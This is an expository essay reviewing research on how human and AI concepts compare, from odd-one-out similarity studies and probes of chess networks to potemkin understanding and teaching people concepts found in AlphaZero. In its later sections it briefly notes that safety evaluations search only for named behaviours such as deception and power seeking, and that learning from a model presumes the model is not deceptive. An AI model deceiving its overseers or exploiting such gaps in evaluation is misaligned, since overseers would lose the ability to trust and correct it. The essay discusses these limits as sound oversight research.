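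People differ even over what common nouns mean. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people, half about animals and half about American politicians, questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Everyone saw each question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so most answers weren't guesses. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, allowing for inconsistent ones. Among about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people were in the same group ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. Most people didn't notice these differences and expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did.

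Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent for different words. These can't be simple rates of agreement. With only two possible answers, pairs of people agree about half the time even if opinion is evenly split, and more often if it isn't, so agreement on a word couldn't be as low as 33 per cent. The groups are better evidence of how much people differ.

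The differences may not matter much in practice. In a second experiment, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People who disagree about this can still point to the same seals, and they may disagree only about what "graceful" means, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge.

Averages can also hide how people differ. If half the people always say a penguin is more like a chicken and the other half always say it is more like a seal, a model that alternates between the two answers matches the average but doesn't answer like any of them. A fair comparison therefore requires checking whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, and whether its pattern of answers fits any group of people.

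### Two AI systems and 4.7 million choices

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received photographs. Each system judged the same 4.7 million triples that 12,340 people had judged in an earlier study. The researchers then fitted dimensions to each system's choices and kept 66 for each, to match the 66 already found for people.

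| | People | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the dimensions in predicting the same system's new choices | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Highest accuracy possible | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects that the dimensions place in the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human dimension | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Dimensions needed to explain choices about an object | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |

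The first two rows show how well the dimensions describe each system's own choices, not how well those choices agree with people's. They establish that the choices follow a pattern, which is necessary before testing whether that pattern is human.

Du and colleagues consider the overlap in the fourth row substantial, and animals, food and technology do appear as dimensions in people and both AI systems. But the threshold for a match, a correlation of 0.4, is lenient, because a dimension that just meets it accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in its human counterpart. People had dimensions for white, red and black, which both AI systems lacked. The AI systems had narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock. ChatGPT's difficulty with colour came partly from the test, which described the type of object rather than the particular picture. Both AI systems are several generations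 old, so current models may not have these gaps.

Du and colleagues also compared models' answers with their internal representations, using models whose internals are public. For Qwen2-VL, which processes both pictures and text, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those based on its internal representations had a correlation of 0.42. For the language model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. A model's answers can therefore match people's more closely than its internal representations do, so comparing representations can't replace comparing answers.

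### The same choice for different reasons

A person and a vision model might both pair a husky with a wolf, the person because both are canines and the model because both are grey and furry. They would disagree about a grey fur hat, which the model would group with the animals and the person would not.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people with VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs. They fitted 68 dimensions to people's choices and 70 to the network's, then had two experts judge whether each dimension concerned meaning, appearance or both. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. The network relied far more on appearance, or on a mixture of the two, a difference that a single agreement score would not show. Four other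 networks showed the same tendency.

The method depends on people to interpret the dimensions, and AI models can't yet do this reliably. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to describe 1,059 dimensions taken from vision networks. Labels based on these descriptions (meaning, appearance, both or neither) matched the majority of human raters for only 52 per cent of dimensions.

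How human a model's concepts look may also depend on the task used to measure them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested people and models on three tasks: listing the features of things, comparing three things at a time, and rating the similarity of pairs. People's answers implied much the same arrangement of concepts in every task, but the models' arrangements varied from task to task. The study used models from the time of GPT-3, so newer ones may be more consistent.

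People don't write down everything they know when they list a concept's features, so a feature missing from someone's list may still be part of their concept. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) added features suggested by language models to human-written lists, after checking the suggestions against human judgements. The longer lists predicted people's similarity judgements better than the human lists alone.

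### Looking for a concept with a probe

Researchers can also search a model for a concept that people already have. In chess, an outpost is a square where a knight is safe from enemy pawns. To find out whether a chess network distinguishes outposts, researchers record its representation r of many positions with an outpost and many without. They then look for a concept vector v, a list of weights that gives higher totals to the positions with an outpost:

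v · r(with outpost) > v · r(without outpost)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose v is (1, 0, −1). A position with an outpost, whose code is (4, 2, 1), scores 4 − 1 = 3. A position without an outpost, whose code is (2, 5, 1), scores 2 − 1 = 1. The position with the outpost scores higher, so the vector ranks this pair correctly. In this procedure, called probing, researchers test the vector on new positions, where guessing would rank half the pairs correctly.

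A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the model uses it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The stronger test is to change the representation along the concept vector. If weakening the "outpost" direction makes a chess network less likely to move its knights to outposts, the network was probably using that direction.

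*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a signal inside a language model that separates coherent from incoherent sentences. The signal worked for new kinds of sentences and predicted the model's own verdicts, but the author doesn't conclude that the model has a concept of impossibility. That conclusion would require evidence that the signal extends to new systems of rules, appears in other domains and models, and helps cause the verdicts.

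### Human concepts in a chess network

The most detailed use of probes to measure conceptual alignment is in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues. They probed a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They tested for six concepts, including outposts and control of the centre, using positions that experts had selected to illustrate them.

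The probes identified the concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but typically with 50 to 65 per cent accuracy by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers are aligned with human thinking and that the deeper layers, which do more to determine the move, become "alien".

The results don't establish that much. A probe may find "pawns in the centre" in the early layers because those layers are close to the raw board, which shows where the pawns are. Running the same probe on the board, or on an untrained network, would show how much the trained network contributes. The deeper layers might also keep a concept in a form that these probes can't detect, or discard it once it has affected the choice of move.

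The researchers also tested whether the concepts carry over to Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the pieces' starting positions. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of the six concepts. The table shows the concept vectors' average accuracy across the concepts.

| Positions used to find the vectors | Positions used to test them | Average accuracy |
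|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Standard chess | 82% |
| Standard chess | Chess960 | 74% |
| Chess960 | Chess960 | 72% |
| Both | Both | 83% |

The abstract gives the drop from standard chess to Chess960 as 10 to 20 per cent, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and type of probe.

Lomasov and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised patterns. This fits the network's play, which falls to near amateur level in Chess960. But vectors found in Chess960 positions did slightly worse than those from standard chess, when they should have done better if the vectors' origin were the only problem. The 240 positions may have been too few to find good vectors, or the concepts may be harder to detect in Chess960, as the researchers suggest. Even so, 74 per cent is well above chance, so part of what the vectors capture carries over to Chess960.

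### Concepts with names attached

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs tried to avoid the gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. They labelled training text with more than 33,000 concepts and built a language model, Steerling-8B, that makes its predictions partly through them. Researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept contributes to the next word, and can strengthen or suppress that contribution.

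A concept that affects the output can still have the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues therefore also ran a study in which annotators named concepts from lists of words. If several people independently choose the same name, the words make sense to people as a group. But people given "wolf", "howl", "pack" and "snow" would probably choose "wolf", even if the model mostly used the concept for snow. A better test would have people use the name to predict which new texts activate the concept.

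### Defining a concept and applying it

People usually take a good definition as a sign of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference works for people because they misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining one and when writing one. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, are enough to expose the error. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail on others. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding". In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

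"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but still made many mistakes when using the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task after a correct definition | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | About 28% |
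| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% |

The paper reports 0.55 for the first task because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1. Results also varied widely between models, with Claude 3.5 failing 23 per cent of the writing tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62 per cent.

The researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They support their claim that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes only with examples. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, and many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. The study therefore shows that the models had a gap between defining and applying, but not that the gap is larger than people's or different in kind. Either way, people giving instructions to a model can't rely on a correct definition of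 "confidential" as evidence that it will recognise a confidential document.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent. A model wrote an example that did or didn't fit a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, did so in only about 2 per cent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) extends this idea to a broader set of tests that measure how often a model's judgement agrees with its own earlier use of a concept. Such tests are easy to run because nobody has to supply the right answers, but a model that is consistently wrong can still get a perfect score, for example by always writing haikus of five, eight and five syllables and always accepting them.

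### Results from newer models

Several 2026 studies found similar gaps, though often with causes other than a missing concept. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge single cases with how well they list all the acceptable ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower, and both had a large gap on code. The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests. Turning it on closed the gap where the model could generate the answers by following a rule. People asked to list every mammal will likewise leave out many they would recognise.

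Prompting also affects how well models perform. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could use what they had recognised about people's mental states. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the mental state correctly in 99.4 per cent of cases but applied it correctly in only 27.5 per cent. On another, adding examples to the prompt raised Llama's score from 40.9 to 61.5 per cent and a Qwen model's from 38.0 to 66.5 per cent. These models had some ability that the original questions didn't bring out, but they still made errors when given examples.

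*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the full rules of a database and asked it to classify 100 states as legal or illegal. The model labelled all 50 illegal states correctly and usually identified which rule they broke. But it also labelled all 50 legal states as illegal, wrongly citing the same violation each time, so its overall accuracy was 50%, the same as if it had answered "illegal" without looking at the states.

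The uniform mistake suggests that GPT-5.5 may have misread one rule and applied the misreading consistently. In follow-up tests, a model's own checks used incorrect criteria for what counted as legal, for example in how they treated a record's initial state. A misread rule would be closer to the mistake of the person who was wrong about haiku than to potemkin understanding. It would also be easier to correct, because a few legal examples could reveal the error. GPT-5.5 would have received full marks on a test with only illegal states, just as the wolf classifier would have on familiar pictures.

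### What each method detects

| Method | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices | Which things a system treats as alike | A model can match people's choices for different reasons, and a raw score means little without the human ceiling |
| Dimensions fitted to the choices | The distinctions that best explain the choices | People have to interpret the dimensions, and a lenient threshold makes them look shared |
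| Lists of features | What a system mentions about a concept | People and models leave out things they know |
| Concept probes | Information that a representation contains | The model may not use the information, or the probe may miss it |
| Changes along a concept vector | Whether the representation affects behaviour | The change may also affect other concepts |
| Names chosen from word lists | Whether the words make sense to people as a group | The name may not fit how the model uses the concept |
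| Definition followed by application | Whether a model can use a concept it can explain | Difficult tasks or hurried answers can look like a missing concept |
| Self-consistency | Whether a model accepts its own examples | A model can be consistently wrong |

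## The argument for enlarging and refining human concepts

These tests use human concepts as the standard, so any difference counts against the model. Sometimes, though, the person has the poorer concept. A Go player who sees no point in move 37 may lack a concept that the program uses, and a manager who tells a model to be "fair" may never have decided what fairness requires. Researchers have proposed three ways to improve human concepts: learning new ones from machines, sharpening vague ones, and describing values in richer terms than preferences.

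### Who proposes what

Kim and her colleagues want people to learn some of the concepts that only machines have. Hewitt and colleagues defend this idea most fully. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) add that a language model could teach these concepts itself by tracking what its user does and doesn't understand.

Philosophers call sharpening concepts "conceptual engineering", which Herman Cappelen defines as "assessing and improving our representational devices". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies it to the concept of AI safety and judges rival definitions by how much they explain and how much they help to reduce harm from AI systems. According to *Measuring the right thing* (2025), anyone who chooses a metric for a concept such as fairness is already doing conceptual engineering.

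Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 20 of 100 from another. A bank that lends to exactly those 70 people gives equal treatment to everyone who would repay, but it lends to 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Whether that is fair depends on which comparison "fair" refers to. If a model had exactly the same concept of fairness as the bank's managers, its concept would be equally vague, so the managers have to decide which comparison they mean.

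In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for richer descriptions, which they call "thick models of value". The word "thick" comes from moral philosophy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that thick concepts such as health and humour both describe something and evaluate it, unlike thin ones such as goodness and utility. Care and autonomy are also thick. Calling a nurse caring both praises the nurse and describes how the nurse treats patients.

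### What preferences leave out

A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a person who puts career before relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Some economists try to exclude distorted choices, such as those made under addiction, but they need some idea of what is good for people in order to decide which choices to exclude. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences are unstable, because what helps a person flourish changes between childhood and adulthood.

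Edelman and colleagues think that writing values down in plain language doesn't solve the problem either. A model told to "be helpful" could respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions, because the instruction doesn't connect helpfulness to learning or honesty.

They therefore want some structure that separates values from other things people say and choose. One option is to exclude things, such as wealth, that people want only as a means to something else. Other options are to require a connection to a community's actual practices, to ask whether a value holds up from many points of view, or to accept a new value only if it corrects a flaw in an old one.

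Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection said they would pay attention to things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

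That is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that a model with the graph would treat the girl better. The interviews also have a weakness that Edelman and colleagues identify in other methods. After a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said on their own from what they accepted at the model's suggestion. Edelman and colleagues concede that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

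The contrast with preferences may also be less sharp than it seems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers treating helpfulness or aesthetic quality as a feature in a reward function, much as closeness to the laptop was for the coffee-carrying robot. A designer could then keep the mathematics of preferences and focus on defining the features well. This wouldn't capture people's reasons, but it would make thick concepts useful without replacing the rest of the preference-based approach.

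### *Jeong* and the argument for learning from machines

The interviews help people state what they already care about. Learning concepts from machines is more ambitious, because no person has those concepts yet. Kim introduces the idea with *jeong*, the Korean word for an affection that grows slowly. Someone from another culture would have to understand *jeong* before agreeing with her on values that involve it. She expects a wider gap between people and machines, because they don't share basics such as having a family and wanting to survive. She also thinks unexpected machine behaviour is likely to come from concepts that only machines have.

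Her talk and the paper with Hewitt and Geirhos together suggest an argument with five premises:

1. People and machines conceive of the world differently.
2. The difference will not disappear by itself as models improve.
3. People can't specify or check what they can't conceive.
4. Some machine concepts are within people's reach.
5. Learning them would help people to direct and oversee machines.

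*Jeong* illustrates the argument well, except that Kim knows both Korean and English, so she can notice when a listener has misunderstood and correct them. Nobody has that kind of command of both human concepts and machine-only ones.

### How different are machine concepts?

The odd-one-out studies support a modest version of the difference that Hewitt and colleagues assume, since the vision networks relied more on appearance than people did. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise the stronger possibility that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They imagine a pattern inside a model that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be grouping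 them by a more exact property.

Researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for a matching pattern in a model, so what they find will mostly be familiar. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the shortage of strange discoveries may reflect this way of searching more than what the models contain.

The mathematical argument by Pierucci and colleagues adds little. It rests on the fact that a system's possible states can be grouped in far more ways than anyone could describe. Ten light switches, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to choose a group of those settings, a number with 309 digits. The switches don't use any of these groups, so the same calculation for a language model doesn't show that the model uses them. The researchers acknowledge that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions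 that people lack.

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that whatever gives an AI system's words their meaning will be partly alien. Eklund separates this from the question of whether the meanings themselves are alien. Familiar meanings could have an alien source, since a model might come to mean what we mean by "dog" through a process quite unlike a child's.

### Will scale close the gap?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that some differences between models and people will persist despite more training, even though models that could once barely write a coherent paragraph now write poems and code. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can transform a model's answer for reasons people can't follow. Hewitt and colleagues also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, because such systems will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

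Neither reply is decisive, because sensitivity to a meaningless word looks more like a defect to repair than a concept to learn, and a system can do what people can't without having any concept that they lack. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code long, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to how the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further ahead. People may be unable to follow the proof mainly because it is so long.

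*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives a more careful answer, which depends on the kind of concept. A more advanced system probably won't find a much better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It is more likely to find new theoretical concepts, because people keep replacing those too. The basic concepts of physics have changed since ancient Greece, while the concept of a dog hardly has. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised activities, just as nobody would have thought of a pawn before chess existed. The most plausible version of the second premise therefore seems to be that scale may bring agreement about everyday objects and disagreement about science.

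### Are existing words enough?

Another objection is that people can already describe anything they need to in ordinary language, though sometimes at length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a long description is a poor substitute for a word. Without "house", a speaker would have to describe a house every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but in making it they concede that a description may exist for any concept. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that people can't understand AI using their existing vocabulary. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt again writes that human languages "are not up to the challenge", but he also reports that models can explain newly learned concepts in paragraphs of plain English.

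Existing words can convey *jeong* quickly but incompletely. Kim's description in the talk gives someone new to the concept a rough idea within seconds. The paper with Hewitt and Geirhos adds that *jeong* can mix love with hate, so someone who had heard only the talk would probably misjudge some cases. The objection applies more to new words than to new concepts, because people can learn a new concept through existing words, as Kim's audience began to do.

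### Would a complete map of the model be enough?

Some researchers hope to trace every mechanism inside a neural network, which might make new concepts unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues doubt this would work for large models. They point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system scientists have mapped completely but still do not understand. The comparison is imperfect, because the worm's map shows which cells connect but not everything about how they affect one another, whereas researchers can read and change every number in an artificial network.

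A better argument for enlarging human concepts starts from the fact that a network's own calculations already give a complete low-level description of what it does, yet nobody thinks that reading them amounts to understanding the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point with physics, where it remains unclear whether the laws of heat follow from the laws of particles. Someone therefore has to summarise the low-level description, and the summary needs concepts. These could be concepts humans already have, so the argument supports abstraction in general more than it supports learning anything new from the machine.

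### Checking what nobody understands

The Riemann proof is also a counterexample to the premise that people can't check what they can't conceive. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as almost unreadable, but independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several proof-checking programs. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight. Their objection is a reason to want to understand the proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the proof's correctness.

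The check was possible because mathematicians understood the hypothesis and the rules for a valid step were exact. An instruction to treat patients with care has no such rules. People therefore need a concept of the result they want, and they need a concept of the process only when they cannot reliably test the result.

Oversight of AI systems often lacks such a test. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety evaluations look for things people can already name, such as deception and power seeking, but the model may choose its actions by other distinctions. Yet their proposed method shows that a name isn't always necessary. Researchers would find a stable pattern inside a model, change it and measure what happens, and only then ask what it means. If suppressing a nameless pattern stopped a model from leaking passwords, the researchers would gain some control without a new concept. But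 they would still have little idea what else the pattern did, so they would have little basis for predicting how the model would behave in a new situation.

### Should machines adopt human concepts instead?

Hewitt and colleagues only briefly address the option of making the machine do the learning, which may seem simpler, when they criticise the search for human concepts in machines as a "one way street". Kim responds more directly with the history of saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018, she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's numbers with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps looked almost the same as before. She blames the failure on researchers who pretended that machines think in human concepts.

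Her own solution suggests a different diagnosis, because it improves the measurement without requiring a machine-only concept. She recommends first deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, if the question is how a feature affects the output, trying many small changes to the input. The episode shows that an explanation can look convincing and be wrong, but not that teaching machines human concepts is hopeless.

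The objection seems right for values. If a hospital tells a model to respect patients' autonomy, the model should learn what the hospital means, and the hospital has no reason to adopt the model's version. The case for learning from machines is stronger where their concepts work better, as in chess or possibly medicine, because a machine restricted to human concepts might lose the ability that made it useful. Hewitt and colleagues want humans and models to learn concepts from each other, and in two of their three experiments they teach a human concept to a model.

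### Concepts that may be out of reach

People have learned from superhuman programs. Four chess grandmasters got better at new positions after studying AlphaZero's moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and found that their decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. The Go result is weaker evidence that people learned new concepts, since players can also improve by memorising good moves.

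Hewitt and colleagues limit their proposal to concepts within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can manage with help but not alone. This limit makes the fourth premise easier to defend but narrows the conclusion. If the machine concepts that matter most for safety lie outside the zone, learning the others will not help much.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines "alien concepts" as machine concepts that affect a model's behaviour and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. It calls the opposite hope "explanatory optimism" and states it as a conjecture. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given good explanations, memory aids and enough time. The weak form is that they could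 understand most of it. The paper argues for neither form, but says researchers should reconsider their approach if the weak form turns out to be false.

The conjecture draws on an analogy with computers, any of which can imitate any other if it has enough memory and time. The analogy leaves out whether an overseer would understand the result and how long that would take. A person with unlimited paper could work through every multiplication in a language model by hand and understand it no better. And a concept that takes 200 years to learn is out of reach in practice, even if nothing rules it out in principle.

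It would also be hard to recognise an alien concept. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for stable patterns that influence behaviour but that nobody has managed to describe. Such a pattern might be alien, or nobody may have thought of the right description yet. Kim's listeners could not have told which was true of *jeong* before someone explained it to them.

The least secure of the five premises is that learning machine concepts improves oversight. Kim asks who should do the learning and how anyone would verify it, given that even good doctors disagree. Most fields lack the ratings and clear winners that chess has. The people who oversee AI systems are also seldom as expert in their fields as grandmasters are in chess, and what they learn about one model may not apply to its replacement. Kim and colleagues add that their method depends on the model cooperating as a teacher, which makes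 it less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive.

### Taking over a model's errors

Even a cooperative teacher can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people classified cases in a simulated medical task, some of them with advice from a biased AI system. Those who had received the advice made the system's mistakes on their own after the advice stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up study, notes that the task was easy enough for people to do well without help and that the system's errors were noticeable. It found that a warning reduced the effect. It also cites a case in which clinicians seem to have picked up a model's criteria just by seeing its predictions repeatedly.

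*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* likewise found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased systems became more biased, across several kinds of judgement. None of these people had set out to learn a concept, but they absorbed a way of sorting cases and applied it to new ones, which is close to learning a concept. Deliberate teaching could strengthen this effect, or weaken it if the teaching included the concept's known failures.

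For an overseer, losing independence may be worse than losing accuracy. Suppose a model misjudges 10 of 100 cases. A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, will catch about nine of the ten errors. A reviewer who has completely adopted the model's concept is also right in 90 cases, but catches none of the errors. For example, someone who had learned "wolf" from the snow classifier would judge its wrong answers to be correct.

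The same could happen to a whole society. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that language models favour the perspectives of English-speaking and wealthier populations, and that people absorb these perspectives from the models' writing. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were generally less willing to adopt an expression if they thought it came from an AI system. But people in groups with many AI agents became the most willing to adopt the agents' expressions and were the least satisfied with the resulting consensus. Pressure to conform can therefore lead people to adopt an AI system's wording even when they don't think it is an improvement.

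The danger is smaller where something outside both the person and the model can expose a bad concept. A chess player who adopts a mistaken idea from AlphaZero will start losing games, but someone who adopts a model's idea of a good answer, or of care, may never find out if it is mistaken. In those areas, it would be sensible to compare the judgements of reviewers who have learned the model's concept with those of reviewers who have not.

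## Teaching people concepts found inside AI systems

Chess suits experiments on learning from machines because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Earlier research, such as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that players already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

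### Finding a concept that has no name

Probing for a concept such as an outpost requires positions that people have already labelled, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't know. Schut and colleagues instead used the lines of play that AlphaZero chose and rejected in each position. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out many possible continuations.

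The researchers assumed that some concept might explain the choice. For example, the chosen line might make White's pieces more active. They therefore looked for a concept vector v that gives the positions in the chosen line higher scores than the matching positions in a rejected line:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's representation of the position after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. Minimising the total size of the numbers in v tends to make most of them zero, which keeps irrelevant detail out of the concept. A vector of all zeros would meet the condition as written, so a working version also has to require the chosen line to lead by some minimum amount.

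Suppose each position has a code of three numbers and the chosen line must lead by at least 2.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Lead with v = (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 2) | 2 |
| After two moves | (6, 1, 4) | (3, 2, 4) | 3 |

The vector (1, −1, −1) would separate the lines even more, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 3 instead of 1, so the method picks (1, 0, 0).

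Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. They reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero had rated about equally, since its choice between them could be arbitrary.

They also tried to look where unfamiliar concepts were most likely, using positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so a concept that separates them is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.

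To choose which layers of the network to search, the researchers measured how many independent directions its representations spanned, using 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the representations spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In layer 23, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions from AlphaZero's games didn't span more directions than those from the grandmasters' games, so greater variety in the positions doesn't explain the difference. Extra directions are only a rough sign of extra concepts, but they gave the researchers a reason to search those two layers.

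### Keeping what a weaker network can learn

Many of the resulting vectors fitted only a single position or represented something players already knew. The researchers first kept only the ones that AlphaZero could teach to a weaker version of itself.

1. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one.
2. As the student, they took the latest version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
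3. They trained the student on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest by counting how often it now picked the same move as the teacher.

In training, they adjusted the student to reduce:

loss = sum over the training positions of KL(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

Both networks assign a probability to each possible move. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match.

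This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the rest, the student reached a level after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes that AlphaZero had reached after between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

The researchers compared these students with others that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that had trained on prototypes improved more, both on prototypes of the same concept and on random positions. So part of the benefit came from the prototypes being good chess lessons in general, whatever the concept. People who study prototypes could also improve partly for this reason.

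### Keeping what human games express less well

The next filter was for novelty. From each collection of games, the researchers calculated a set of basic directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and measured how closely a mixture of the first k directions could reproduce the concept vector:

error = smallest possible value of ‖v − (b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₖuₖ)‖²

novelty = error with directions from human games − error with directions from AlphaZero's games

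The numbers b₁ to bₖ are the weights in the mixture. If human games leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed a further 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

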